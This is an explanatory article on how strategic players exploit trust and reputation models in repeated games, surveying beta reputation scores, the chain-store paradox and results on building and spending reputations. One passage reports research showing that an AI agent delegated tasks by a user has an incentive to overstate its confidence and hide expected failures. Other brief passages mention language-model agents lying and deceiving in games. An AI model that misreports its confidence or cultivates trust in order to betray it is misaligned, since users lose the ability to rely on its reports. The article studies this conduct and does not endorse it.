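# How strategic agents exploit trust and reputation models in repeated games

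## What is a trust model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A *trust model* is any rule that predicts a player's future behaviour from its observed past behaviour in repeated dealings. A shopper uses one when returning to a seller who delivered last time, as does a poker player who tracks how often an opponent bets. The prediction is reliable as long as the other player would behave the same way whether or not anyone was predicting it. A player that knows about the rule may exploit it by behaving well for a while to earn trust, then betraying that trust for profit.

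*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes an early online case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other favourably. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through at the last moment. Economists have studied the general problem since the early 1980s under the name "reputation". Computer scientists came to it through poker programs and through scores for online traders and software agents. Researchers now have large language models play the same kinds of game.

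### Repeated games and what the players can see

In a *repeated game*, players face the same situation again and again, like two neighbouring petrol stations that set their prices every morning. The *stage game* is the single game they repeat, which here is one morning's choice of prices. Repetition matters because players can respond later to what happens now. For example, a station that undercuts its neighbour today may face a price war tomorrow.

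Under *imperfect information*, a player chooses without knowing something relevant, such as the other player's cards in poker. Under *imperfect monitoring*, players see only a noisy or partial signal of what others did. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) gives the example of a firm whose effort makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it, so a bad product does not prove the firm was lazy. Either can occur without the other. For example, a customer may have a perfect record of every past delivery and still not know what sort of seller made them.

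### The buyer and the seller

One small game illustrates most of what follows. In each round, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If trusted, the seller either honours the deal or betrays the buyer.

| What happens in the round | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer declines | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer trusts, the seller honours | 1 | 1 |
| The buyer trusts, the seller betrays | 2 | −1 |

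This is a special case of the game in *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020), where one long-lived seller meets a new buyer in every round and each buyer can look up how earlier rounds ended. If the two played only once, a trusted seller would cheat for a payoff of 2 rather than honour the deal for 1. The buyer would foresee this and decline, so both would get 0, even though both would do better if the deal were honoured. The seller can therefore benefit from a good reputation, and the buyer from being able to tell when to trust it.

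If the buyer thinks the seller will honour the deal with probability *p*, trusting brings 1 with probability *p* and −1 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 2*p* − 1. Declining brings 0. Trusting is therefore at least as good as declining when *p* is 1/2 or more (at exactly 1/2 the buyer is indifferent, and by convention here it trusts). Pei's general formula for the cutoff is *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the buyer's gain from an honoured deal and *c* its loss from a betrayal. A buyer who stood to gain 1 and lose 3 would need a probability of at least 3/4. The calculation assumes that the buyer considers only the current round. A buyer who expected to return many times might take a slightly bad bet to learn about the seller.

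The buyer records the seller's choice only in rounds where it trusts the seller. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a person's decision to delegate tasks to an AI agent in the same way, so she learns whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates. Once the buyer's trust model puts the seller below 1/2, the buyer stops trusting and therefore stops collecting the evidence that might have raised that estimate.

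### Counting good and bad acts

The simplest trust models count. Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system takes the number of good acts and the number of bad acts on record and computes

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

The result is a *trust score*, an estimate of the probability that the seller will behave well next time. The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that the seller has a fixed probability of honouring, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Updating that assumption on the record gives a curve called a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. With no record the score is 1/2, which is just enough for this buyer to trust a newcomer. After 9 good acts and no bad ones it is (9 + 1)/(9 + 0 + 2) = 10/11, or about 0.91. If the tenth act is a betrayal, the score drops only to 10/12, about 0.83. It stays at 1/2 or above as long as the record has at least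 as many good acts as bad ones.

For a single decision, a player loses nothing by reducing the whole curve to its mean. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that a player's expected payoff against a distribution of possible opponent strategies equals its payoff against their average. But the mean leaves out how certain the estimate is. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. A seller with no history and one with 50 good and 50 bad acts both score 1/2, but one more good act raises the new seller's score to 2/3 and the established seller's to only about 0.505.

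Jøsang and Ismail also offer a version with forgetting, because a trader's behaviour may change and old feedback may then be misleading. Before recording each new act, the system multiplies both running totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 keeps all past feedback at full weight, while a factor of 0 counts only the latest act. With a factor of 0.9, nine good acts add up to about 6.1 instead of 9. The table shows the same seller over nine honoured deals and then a betrayal.

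| Forgetting factor | Score after 9 good acts | Score after a betrayal in the tenth | Highest score that good acts can approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.909 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.877 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.4998 | 0.75 |

Forgetting makes the score respond faster when a seller's behavior gets worse, but it also limits how much trust a blameless seller can earn. In the last row, a single betrayal takes the seller just below the cutoff. This buyer then declines and records nothing further, so the seller never gets back above the cutoff.

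Both versions assume that future behaviour will resemble past behaviour. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) state the plain version's assumption that each party has a fixed probability of behaving well. That might be true of a careless seller, but not of one who decides each time according to what it stands to gain, because its probability of behaving well can depend on its score.

### Beliefs about what kind of seller it is

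Economists usually start instead with the buyer's uncertainty about the seller's character. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain that if the buyer knows the seller's payoffs for certain, the game after a hundred honoured deals is the same as it was at the start, so standard theory gives no reason to think the next deal is safer than the first. Past conduct becomes informative once the buyer thinks the seller may be one of several types. A *commitment type* always follows one fixed strategy, whatever its incentives. A *strategic type* chooses whatever serves its own payoff, which can include imitating a commitment type. The seller's reputation is, in effect, the buyer's *posterior*, the probability the buyer gives to each type after updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule.

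Suppose the buyer begins by giving a probability of 0.2 to a commitment type that always honours, and 0.8 to a strategic type that it expects to honour half the time at this stage. It trusts, and the seller honours. To update, the buyer multiplies each prior probability by the chance that this type would have done what the seller did:

- commitment type: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- strategic type: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

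The two products sum to 0.6, so the posterior on the commitment type is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. If the buyer still expects the strategic type to honour half the time, its prediction for the next round is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, up from 0.6 before the deal. The buyer trusts again because 2/3 is above 1/2.

The figure of one half is an assumption here. In a full analysis, it has to match what a strategic seller would choose when facing a buyer who reasons this way, and most of the mathematics involves finding a figure that does.

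A betrayal affects this model very differently from a count. The commitment type never betrays, so one betrayal reduces its posterior to zero, and no amount of later good behaviour can raise it again. Noise makes the drop smaller. Suppose one in ten honoured orders arrives damaged, betrayed orders are never sound, and the buyer sees only whether the goods are sound. A bad delivery then has probability 0.1 from the commitment type and 0.55 from the strategic type, so it lowers a posterior of 1/3 to 1/12 rather than to zero.

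The set of types can be richer than this. Mailath and Samuelson allow commitment types that randomise, for instance by exerting high effort two thirds of the time. In Pei's model, every seller is tempted to betray trust, and sellers differ only in how much honouring it costs them. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user learns about an agent's honesty and ability together, so a single observation can raise the user's belief in one while lowering it in the other.

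### Who plays these games

The research studies several kinds of players, and results for one kind may not hold for another. A *scripted agent* is a program that follows a fixed strategy, such as tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A learning agent adjusts its moves to what it has observed. The simplest kind is the *count-based learner*, whose next move depends only on how often the opponent has taken each action. The buyer with the plain beta score is a count-based learner, but not quite one if the score includes forgetting, because the order of the acts then matters too. A *language-model agent* uses a large language model to choose its moves based on a text description of the game and its history.

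Language-model agents can also hold trust models, sometimes only as a rating. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents played six different games in groups that each ran on a single language model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick), and they gave trust scores to the other members of their group. One set-up in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to calculate trust. The language model reports how many good and bad acts it saw from each negotiating partner, a beta score with forgetting turns the counts into a number, and the agents carry that number into their next negotiation.

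### What counts as exploiting trust

*Trust exploitation* means shaping another player's trust model through one's own behaviour and then profiting by acting against the prediction. Both parts are necessary. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until a stranger agrees to play for money and then plays well. The prediction need not be flattering, since the shark profits from a reputation for being bad at pool. In the eBay case, the honest sales fit the definition. The favourable ratings that the sellers gave each other are closer to forging the record, because they were not based on any conduct towards a buyer.

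Several neighbouring things look similar from the victim's side. Take a seller who tosses a coin each round and betrays on tails. It betrays the buyer in about half of their deals, and the buyer never knows which deals those will be. But a trust model that estimates a probability of 1/2 has it right, and the seller is not acting against any prediction. Ahmadi and colleagues draw the line in the same place: they count play according to a fixed, publicly known random strategy as unpredictable but not deceptive. Bluffing in poker at a fixed rate falls on the same side of that line. (Many earlier authors did model deception as randomisation, so the word does not mean the same thing across the literature.)

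Honest error is harder to separate from exploitation because, under imperfect monitoring, a damaged parcel and a betrayal can produce the same entry in the record. Arghal and colleagues show that this ambiguity gives agents an incentive to overstate their confidence. If a user believes an agent always reports its confidence truthfully, she will read a failed task as an honest mistake, so an agent that expects to fail can claim high confidence without damaging its reputation. Exploitation differs from error in that it depends on the trust model. An exploiting seller would behave differently if nobody tracked its reputation, whereas an error-prone seller would make the same errors. An observer who has only the record often cannot check how the seller would behave without it.

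Poker players use "exploit" in yet another sense. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent but does not take full advantage of weak ones. *Opponent exploitation* means departing from equilibrium to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sun give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row, against whom it seems sensible to play more paper. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a poker program to exploit opponents using the record of earlier hands, partly against hand-written weak players that never adapt. Nobody misled the rock player into making that mistake. But the exploiter now relies on a model of its opponent, so it can be exploited too. Ganzfried and Sun describe an opponent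 who starts out very cautious and turns aggressive just as the other side begins to take advantage of the caution. They add that the cautious image may have arisen by chance from a run of poor cards, and that the player may notice it only later. In that case, only the second half of the definition applies.

### Measuring the gain

Whether exploitation is profitable depends on the baseline. The 1 per round that a seller earns by always honouring the trust of a buyer who always trusts seems like the natural baseline, but a seller can earn more than that without misleading anybody.

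Suppose the seller announces that it will honour with probability *q*, and the buyer believes it. The buyer trusts if *q* is at least 1/2. The seller then earns *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2 = 2 − *q* per round, so it does best at *q* = 1/2, where it earns 1.5. This is its *Stackelberg payoff*, the most it could earn by announcing a strategy, possibly a random one, and being believed. Ahmadi and colleagues use this payoff as the benchmark for non-deceptive play and call any gain above it the *deception bonus*, which is zero in some games.

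A seller who builds up trust, betrays it now and then, and averages 1.3 per round has exploited the buyer's trust model. It has done better than an honest seller but worse than a seller with a public coin, so an experiment that reported only the gain of 0.3 over honesty would overestimate what deception added. However, a real seller may have no way to prove that it is tossing a coin, and it can't earn 1.5 unless the buyer believes it. Honest play is therefore the more realistic benchmark for many sellers. The buyer's losses need to be measured separately from the seller's gains. The buyer averages 0 per round against the announced coin, compared with 1 against an honest seller, so a seller can eliminate the buyer's expected gain from trade without earning any deception bonus.

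## Why would a self-interested player build a good reputation and then spend it?

A seller who meets a buyer only once has no reason to honour the deal. Repeated dealings can provide one, because a seller who cheats now may lose future customers. But in 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a case, known as the *chain-store paradox*, in which repetition makes no difference as long as everyone knows how many rounds there will be.

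A chain store has a monopoly in each of several towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the chain can fight it with a price war that hurts both sides, or acquiesce and share the market. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs like this, with *a* greater than 1 and *b* between 0 and 1:

| What happens in the town | Monopolist's payoff | Entrant's payoff |
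|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | *a* | 0 |
| The entrant enters, the monopolist acquiesces | 0 | *b* |
| The entrant enters, the monopolist fights | −1 | *b* − 1 |

Selten argued that the monopolist never fights, even though fighting the first few entrants seems an obvious way to scare off the rest. In the last town, no later rival is watching, so the monopolist acquiesces, and the last entrant, foreseeing this, enters. In the second-last town, a fight would lower the monopolist's payoff by 1 and could not change what happens in the last town, so the monopolist acquiesces there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters.

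Milgrom and Roberts (1981) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the chain had fought every earlier entrant, the next one would still expect it to acquiesce. They contrast this with shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, and trace the paradox to the assumption that the monopolist's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

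### A small doubt about the monopolist

Kreps and Wilson relax that assumption slightly. Entrants believe there is a small probability that the monopolist is *strong*, meaning that it prefers fighting (payoff 0) to acquiescing (payoff −1). A strong monopolist always fights, so it behaves like a commitment type. A *weak* monopolist has the payoffs in the table and is the strategic type. Only the monopolist knows its type, and every entrant sees all earlier moves.

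Kreps and Wilson number the entrants backwards, so entrant 1 is the last. In the equilibrium they find, entrant *n* stays out if its posterior probability that the monopolist is strong is above *b*ⁿ, and enters if it is below. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/*a*. The last entrant's threshold is *b* because only a strong monopolist would fight it, so entering brings *b* minus the posterior on average. Earlier thresholds are lower because a weak monopolist may also fight, to look strong to later entrants.

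The posterior changes only when somebody enters. If the monopolist acquiesces, the posterior falls to zero and stays there. If it fights entrant *n*, the posterior rises to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or stays the same if it was already higher. The weak monopolist never fights entrant 1. It fights any other entrant *n* for certain if the posterior is already at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise fights with the probability that makes Bayes' rule give *b*ⁿ⁻¹ after a fight.

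Kreps and Wilson's example has a prior of 1/10 and *b* = 1/2. The thresholds, counting back from the last entrant, are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If there are twenty entrants, entrants 20 to 4 stay out because 1/10 is above their thresholds, so there are no fights and the posterior stays at 1/10.

Entrant 3 enters, since 1/10 is below 1/8. The weak monopolist fights with probability 1/3. The entrant therefore expects a fight with probability 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/3 = 4/10, so entering brings 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average. If the monopolist acquiesces, it reveals that it is weak, and the last two entrants enter unopposed. If it fights, the posterior rises to (1/10)/(4/10) = 1/4.

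That puts entrant 2 at its threshold, and it stays out with probability 1/*a*. If it enters, the weak monopolist again fights with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. A second fight would raise the posterior to 1/2 and make entrant 1 indifferent too. If entrant 2 stays out, the posterior remains at 1/4 and entrant 1 enters. A weak monopolist gives in to entrant 1 because it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

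The weak monopolist has to randomise because if entrants expected it always to fight entrant 3, or never to, it would gain by doing the opposite. If it always fought, a fight would carry no information. The posterior would stay at 1/10 and entrant 2 would enter anyway, so the monopolist would lose 1 for nothing. If it never fought, a fight would prove that the monopolist was strong and keep out both remaining entrants, and a weak monopolist would willingly lose 1 for that. If it fights with probability 1/3, a fight raises the posterior to the level at which entrant 2 is willing to randomise too. Entrant 2 then stays out with probability 1/*a*, which is worth *a* × 1/*a* = 1 to the monopolist, exactly what it loses by fighting.

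With twenty towns, a weak monopolist expects to earn 17*a*, compared with nothing if everyone knew it was weak. The size of the entrants' doubt matters little. Even a one-in-a-thousand prior probability that the monopolist is strong would keep out every entrant until nine towns remained. In a long enough game, those last few towns hardly affect the monopolist's average payoff.

There are other equilibria, including one in which the entrants take fighting as a sign of *weakness*, which gives even a strong monopolist a reason to acquiesce. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that a fight never lower the entrants' estimate that the monopolist is strong. This condition leaves only one equilibrium course of play, except at a few exact values of the prior.

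Entrants' doubt doesn't have to be about the monopolist's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that every entrant might know the monopolist is weak but be unsure whether the others know. Each would then expect the monopolist to fight to impress the rest. Milgrom and Roberts instead assume that entrants are unsure whether the firm simply follows a rule such as "always fight" or "always share". They find that any firm willing to fight with a given number of markets left is also willing to fight with more, since a reputation is worth more when the firm can use it more often.

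### From toughness to trust

The logic works equally well for a reputation for honesty. Suppose the seller from the earlier buyer-and-seller game will meet exactly twenty buyers, each of whom sees the full record and begins with a prior of 1/10 that the seller is a commitment type that always honours. Honouring a deal costs a strategic seller 1 compared with betraying, just as a fight cost the monopolist 1, and a buyer again needs a probability of 1/2. Working back from the last buyer gives the same thresholds as in the chain-store example. This is how the game runs as long as the buyers keep trusting and the seller keeps honouring:

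| Buyers left | Posterior that the seller is the honest type | What the buyer does | Chance that a strategic seller honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 1/10 | trusts | 1 |
| 4 | 1/10 | trusts | 7/9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | trusts with probability 1/2 | 3/7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | trusts with probability 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | trusts with probability 1/2 | 0 |

(The last three buyers are indifferent, but they can't all simply trust. If they did, a strategic seller would honour for certain beforehand, and honouring would no longer raise the posterior.)

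A strategic seller earns 1 from each of the first sixteen buyers and expects 2 in total from the last four, for an expected total of 18. If the buyers were sure it was strategic, it would earn nothing.

After sixteen honoured deals the posterior is still 1/10, because both types would have honoured them. The buyers trust the seller because even a dishonest one has a reason to behave while many buyers remain. By then a plain beta score would have risen to 17/18, or about 0.94, just as the seller's reason to behave was running out.

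None of these buyers would do better on average by declining to trust, though any one of them may regret trusting. The fourth-last buyer faces a betrayal with probability 0.2 and still gains 0.6 on average, while the last three break even. A strategic player can therefore profit from betraying observers who reason this well, even though they don't lose on average by trusting.

Imitation can also benefit both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In an example from Mailath's *Reputation Effects* (2007), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. If the players know which round is last, backward induction again leads them to defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that this changes if each player thinks there is some chance, however small, that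 the other is a tit-for-tat player. If the game is long enough, strategic players cooperate in the early rounds, and both cooperate in nearly all rounds. A player who defects early reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat and loses the cooperation that would have followed. Near the end, there is less future cooperation to lose, so cooperation breaks down in the last few rounds.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applies the idea to people who depend on someone whose motives they don't know, such as an adviser. The adviser can't establish its reliability just by claiming it, so it has to give accurate and valuable information until others believe it. Sobel works out when the adviser gains by exploiting that credibility. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), trust-building usually comes first in equilibria of this kind, and the exploitation that follows permanently destroys the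 trust. In their own model, a spy's target knows the spy is an enemy but not whether it has a secret source. The spy leaves its information unused for a while to appear ignorant, and it benefits because the target underestimates it and becomes less careful.

### How often can the observers be surprised?

Solving such games exactly is laborious, and the solution depends on which types the observers consider possible. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) avoids these problems by putting a lower bound on the strategic player's payoff without solving for the equilibrium.

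A standard example is a firm that faces a new customer in every round, with no last round. The firm chooses high or low effort while the customer chooses a high-priced or a low-priced product, and later customers see how much effort the firm made. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | High-priced product | Low-priced product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

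A customer prefers the high-priced product if the probability of high effort is above 1/2. Low effort always saves the firm something, so in a single round the firm would choose low effort and earn 1.

Suppose customers begin with a prior of 0.1 that the firm is a commitment type that always makes high effort, and a strategic firm imitates that type. By Bayes' rule, each observation of high effort divides the posterior on the commitment type by the probability that customers had given to high effort. If that probability was at most *q*, the posterior grows by a factor of at least 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.5 it at least doubles each time, from 0.1 to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8. A fourth doubling is impossible because it would take the posterior above 1. So customers can be this surprised, and choose the low-priced product, in at most three rounds. Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024) gives the general limit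 as log(prior)/log(*q*), which here is about 3.3.

How much this is worth depends on the firm's patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a payoff one round later counts for δ times as much. In the worst case, the three bad rounds come first and yield 0 each, and every later round yields 2. The firm's discounted average payoff is then 2δ³, or about 1.94 when δ is 0.99. With a prior of one in a thousand, there could be nine bad rounds, and the average would still be about 1.83.

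The strategic firm can always imitate the commitment type, so no equilibrium can give it less than imitation would. As δ approaches 1, that minimum approaches 2. Mailath notes that if customers know the firm's type, its equilibrium payoff could be anything from 1 to 2, even when it is quite patient. A slight doubt about the firm's type therefore rules out payoffs well below 2 for a very patient firm.

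For this to work, customers only have to expect high effort. They need not conclude that the firm is committed, because they may think a strategic firm would exert high effort too. The firm does not have to exert high effort every time. If customers also think the firm might randomise, exerting high effort slightly more than half the time, a patient strategic firm can earn close to 2.5, its Stackelberg payoff. Pei notes that in models with commitment types of this kind, a patient seller cannot earn more than its Stackelberg payoff. Deceiving buyers who update correctly therefore cannot lift a very patient seller above that limit, although it may still earn far more than it would if they knew its type.

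The argument relies on customers seeing the firm's effort even when they choose the cheap product. In the trust game, a buyer who declines learns nothing, so a seller whom nobody trusts has no chance to surprise anyone. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changing when players don't move at the same time. Pei explains that in the infinitely repeated trust game, the seller can still earn nothing in some equilibria, even when there is a small chance that the seller is an honest type.

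### When every seller is tempted

In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei drops the convenient but perhaps unrealistic assumption that some sellers never betray trust, whatever they stand to gain. Even the most reliable seller, the one that gives up the least by honouring trust, is therefore tempted to cheat.

This limits what a reputation can bring. The seller with the lowest cost has nobody better to imitate, and it can earn no more than it would by always honouring. Every other seller can earn more than that, but less than its Stackelberg payoff. Pei's formula for a patient seller's highest equilibrium payoff is

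Stackelberg payoff × (1 − θ) / (1 − γθ),

where θ is the lowest cost of honouring that buyers think possible, as a share of what a betrayal brings in, and γ is the probability of honouring that buyers require. In the earlier game, betrayal brings in 2 and honouring costs 1 of that, so the seller's own cost share is 0.5. Suppose buyers think the share could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. This seller's Stackelberg payoff is 1.5, and the formula gives 1.5 × 0.8/0.9, or about 1.33. Only the lowest possible cost affects the multiplier. As that cost approaches zero, the seller can get close to the full 1.5.

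The timing of betrayals also changes. When the honest type never betrays, a single betrayal exposes the seller, so it waits until the end to betray. In Pei's equilibria, the seller builds and uses up its reputation gradually. Buyers keep trusting it during a long first phase. Each honoured deal raises its reputation, and each betrayal lowers it by little enough that the seller can rebuild it. A betrayal reveals less about a higher-cost seller because the lowest-cost seller sometimes betrays too. A higher-cost seller betrays for certain only when its reputation is nearly perfect.

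The first phase ends when the seller's reputation becomes perfect or when the seller has betrayed too often. Learning then stops, and in each later round either the seller honours the deal or the buyer declines. A more patient seller can prolong the first phase. Over the whole game, with later rounds discounted, the seller with a cost share of 0.5 honours about 4/9 of the time and betrays about 4/9 of the time, and the buyer declines in the remaining 1/9. Pei sees some support for the gradual pattern in studies of online markets, where one recent bad rating has little effect on the sales or prices of a seller with many good ones.

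### How much the observers have to know

All these results assume something about what the observers believe, and some of the assumptions are more demanding than others. The prior is a weak point in games with a known end. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst could derive almost any outcome by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they see nothing in game theory that would guide the choice. Wolitzky describes a later theorem that largely confirms this suspicion. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, in long games between long-lived players, a small chance of a suitably designed commitment type can support any payoffs better than those of a stage-game equilibrium.

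The counting argument requires only that customers give some probability to the type worth imitating, whatever other types they have in mind. Without that, reputation may not help. As Mailath notes, a firm gains nothing if customers suspect only that it might be committed to *low* effort. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, prove that uncertainty about the stage-game payoffs alone can produce any commitment type, which answers the complaint that these types are an artificial device.

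When customers see only a noisy signal of effort, a subtler mistake, about what a committed firm's record would look like, can do more damage. Suppose high effort gives a good product 90% of the time and low effort 50%, but customers believe a committed firm would manage 91%. According to *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026), the benefit of reputation then disappears. A patient firm can earn at most 1.75, the same maximum as if customers knew its type, instead of nearly 2. No amount of effort produces 91%, so over time a hard-working firm's record looks less and less like the one customers expect from a committed firm. If customers had expected 85%, the firm could match that by exerting high effort seven times in eight, and could still build a reputation for doing so.

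Knowing the equilibrium matters most near the end of a finite game. Entrant 2 arrives at a posterior of 1/4 only if it knows that a weak monopolist would have fought with probability 1/3. Real entrants may well not calculate this way, and experimenters have since put people in these games to find out. Wolitzky points out that the counting argument requires only two steps of reasoning. The customers respond sensibly to some guess about how a strategic firm behaves, and the firm responds sensibly to them. The firm gets its minimum payoff even if the customers' guess is wrong.

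Both approaches need a long record. If observers see only recent rounds, a seller can betray, wait for the betrayal to drop out of view and start again. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which this cycle repeats endlessly. Trust grows gradually after each betrayal, and the seller betrays whenever the visible record is clean. Noise in the record is a different problem because, under fairly general conditions, it eventually exposes a strategic player.

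The player also has to stay in the game long enough to benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the minimum payoff depends on whether the long-lived player expects to play for a very long time. A firm that may have to close after two rounds can't count on staying open long enough to get past three sceptical customers.

Finally, the customers in these models think only about the current round, whereas a long-lived opponent may hold back even from a player who has behaved well for years, because it fears what that player will do once it starts to cooperate. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a minimum payoff for games with such opponents that is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's. In Kreps and Wilson's version of the chain-store game with a single returning entrant, both sides have a reputation to protect. A weak monopolist keeps fighting and a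 weak entrant keeps entering, each at a loss, until one of them gives in.

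## When does a false reputation wear out?

If customers can see everything a firm does, a strategic firm may be able to pass for a committed one forever. One lapse would reveal its type, and customers could respond by buying the cheap product from then on, so a patient firm never lapses. This threat is weaker when customers see only noisy signals of effort, because a bad product might be bad luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that the false reputation then wears out under fairly general conditions.

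### The theorem

One long-lived player, with a fixed discount factor below 1, meets a new opponent in every round. The player is either strategic or a commitment type that plays the same action, or the same random mix of actions, every time. Everybody sees the same noisy signals. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every signal can follow every action, so no single signal proves anything.
- Over many rounds, the frequencies of the signals reveal any fixed way of playing.
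- Opponents have exactly one best reply to the committed behaviour, and a strategic player facing that reply would do better in the stage game by behaving differently.

If the player is strategic, then in every Nash equilibrium the opponents' posterior belief that the player is the commitment type falls to zero with probability 1.

The effort game from the previous section, with its 90% and 50% chances of a good product, meets these conditions because a firm that always exerts high effort could gain 1 by switching to low effort.

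The third condition excludes some reputations that can last. A firm committed to high effort exactly half the time leaves customers indifferent between the two products. If the signals are informative enough and the firm is patient enough, choosing effort by a fair coin toss in every round is part of an equilibrium even when customers know the firm's type. A strategic firm can therefore keep that reputation forever.

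A false reputation can also wear out under perfect monitoring. If the commitment type randomly chooses high effort three quarters of the time, one round of low effort doesn't prove that the agent is not that type, and the reputation wears out just as it does when monitoring is noisy.

### Why beliefs have to fall

The argument is simplest when customers' choices depend only on their current beliefs about the firm's type. If a strategic firm were certain to make high effort in some round, both types would behave alike in that round. Customers would then learn nothing from the product's quality, and the next customer would act the same way whether it was good or bad, so the firm would gain nothing from its effort. In equilibrium, the strategic firm must therefore slack with some probability in every round, so product quality keeps providing evidence about the firm's type until customers know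 which type they face.

The general proof is by contradiction. Posteriors formed by Bayes' rule always converge, so suppose this one converges to a value above zero.

1. If customers still expected the two types to behave differently, new signals would keep moving the posterior. They must therefore have come to expect nearly constant high effort from a strategic firm too.
2. They buy the high-priced product, and no single signal changes their minds.
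3. The firm eventually realises this. Slacking now brings an immediate gain of 1 and costs almost nothing later, so it slacks.
4. Customers were then wrong to expect high effort, which can't be true in equilibrium.

A single lapse can do little damage to a firm's reputation. Suppose customers believe with probability 0.99 that the firm is the commitment type, and expect a strategic firm to slack all the time. If slacking raises the chance of a bad product from 10% to 50%, one bad product lowers that probability only to about 0.95.

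A firm that habitually slacks in one round out of ten makes good products 86% of the time instead of 90%. If customers know that a strategic firm behaves this way, about 570 rounds of typical evidence will lower the posterior from 0.99 to 1/2, although no single bad product proves that the firm is strategic.

Cripps and colleagues show that behaviour changes along with beliefs, and play eventually approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everybody knows the player's type. Under an extra technical assumption, the effort game has an equilibrium in which, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the firm eventually slacks in every round and customers always buy the cheap product.

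In this version of the theorem, the firm sees all the evidence its customers see, so it can work out what they believe. This is often unrealistic. For example, what a company infers from a market price may depend on its own output, which its rivals don't observe. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to private beliefs and to a single opponent who stays for the whole game.

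However, the player may not know when the opponent's beliefs have settled, and so when a lapse would do little harm. Cripps and colleagues prove that if the opponent keeps acting as though convinced by the reputation, the player eventually becomes convinced that the opponent believes it, so the earlier argument still applies. They also find that the speed at which reputations disappear has the same bound in every equilibrium, and that reputations also disappear in sufficiently long finite games. Their argument relies on discounting, because without it a tiny change in beliefs could still matter through its effects on the distant future.

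### How a patient player can still profit

The theorem is compatible with the guarantee that a very patient firm earns nearly 2 per round because, as Cripps and colleagues explain, the two results take their limits in a different order. The guarantee holds for a given prior if the firm is patient enough, and a smaller prior requires more patience. The theorem fixes the firm's patience and lets the number of rounds grow. Eventually the posterior becomes so small that the firm is no longer patient enough for the guarantee to hold from then on.

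By then the firm may have little left to lose. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after round 570 makes up about 0.3% of its discounted average payoff. The firm that slacks in one round out of ten earns 2.1 per round for as long as customers keep buying the high-priced product. The time of arrival matters more to customers. An early customer who buys the high-priced product from a hard-working firm gets 3, while one who arrives after the reputation has gone gets 1.

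A fast decline would hurt the firm much more. In Vong's model of customers who expect slightly too much of a committed firm, the posterior falls exponentially from the start, so the early gains disappear too. The customers' mistake can even be about something the firm doesn't control, such as the share of customer reports that are inconclusive.

### When observers see only part of the record

In Qingmin Liu's 2011 model, buyers must pay to look up past behaviour. In the 2014 model by Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, which produces the cycle of betrayal and rebuilding from the previous section, buyers see only the last few rounds. Buyers who can still see the last betrayal know that the seller is strategic, but they increasingly trust it because they don't expect it to cheat again until its record looks clean.

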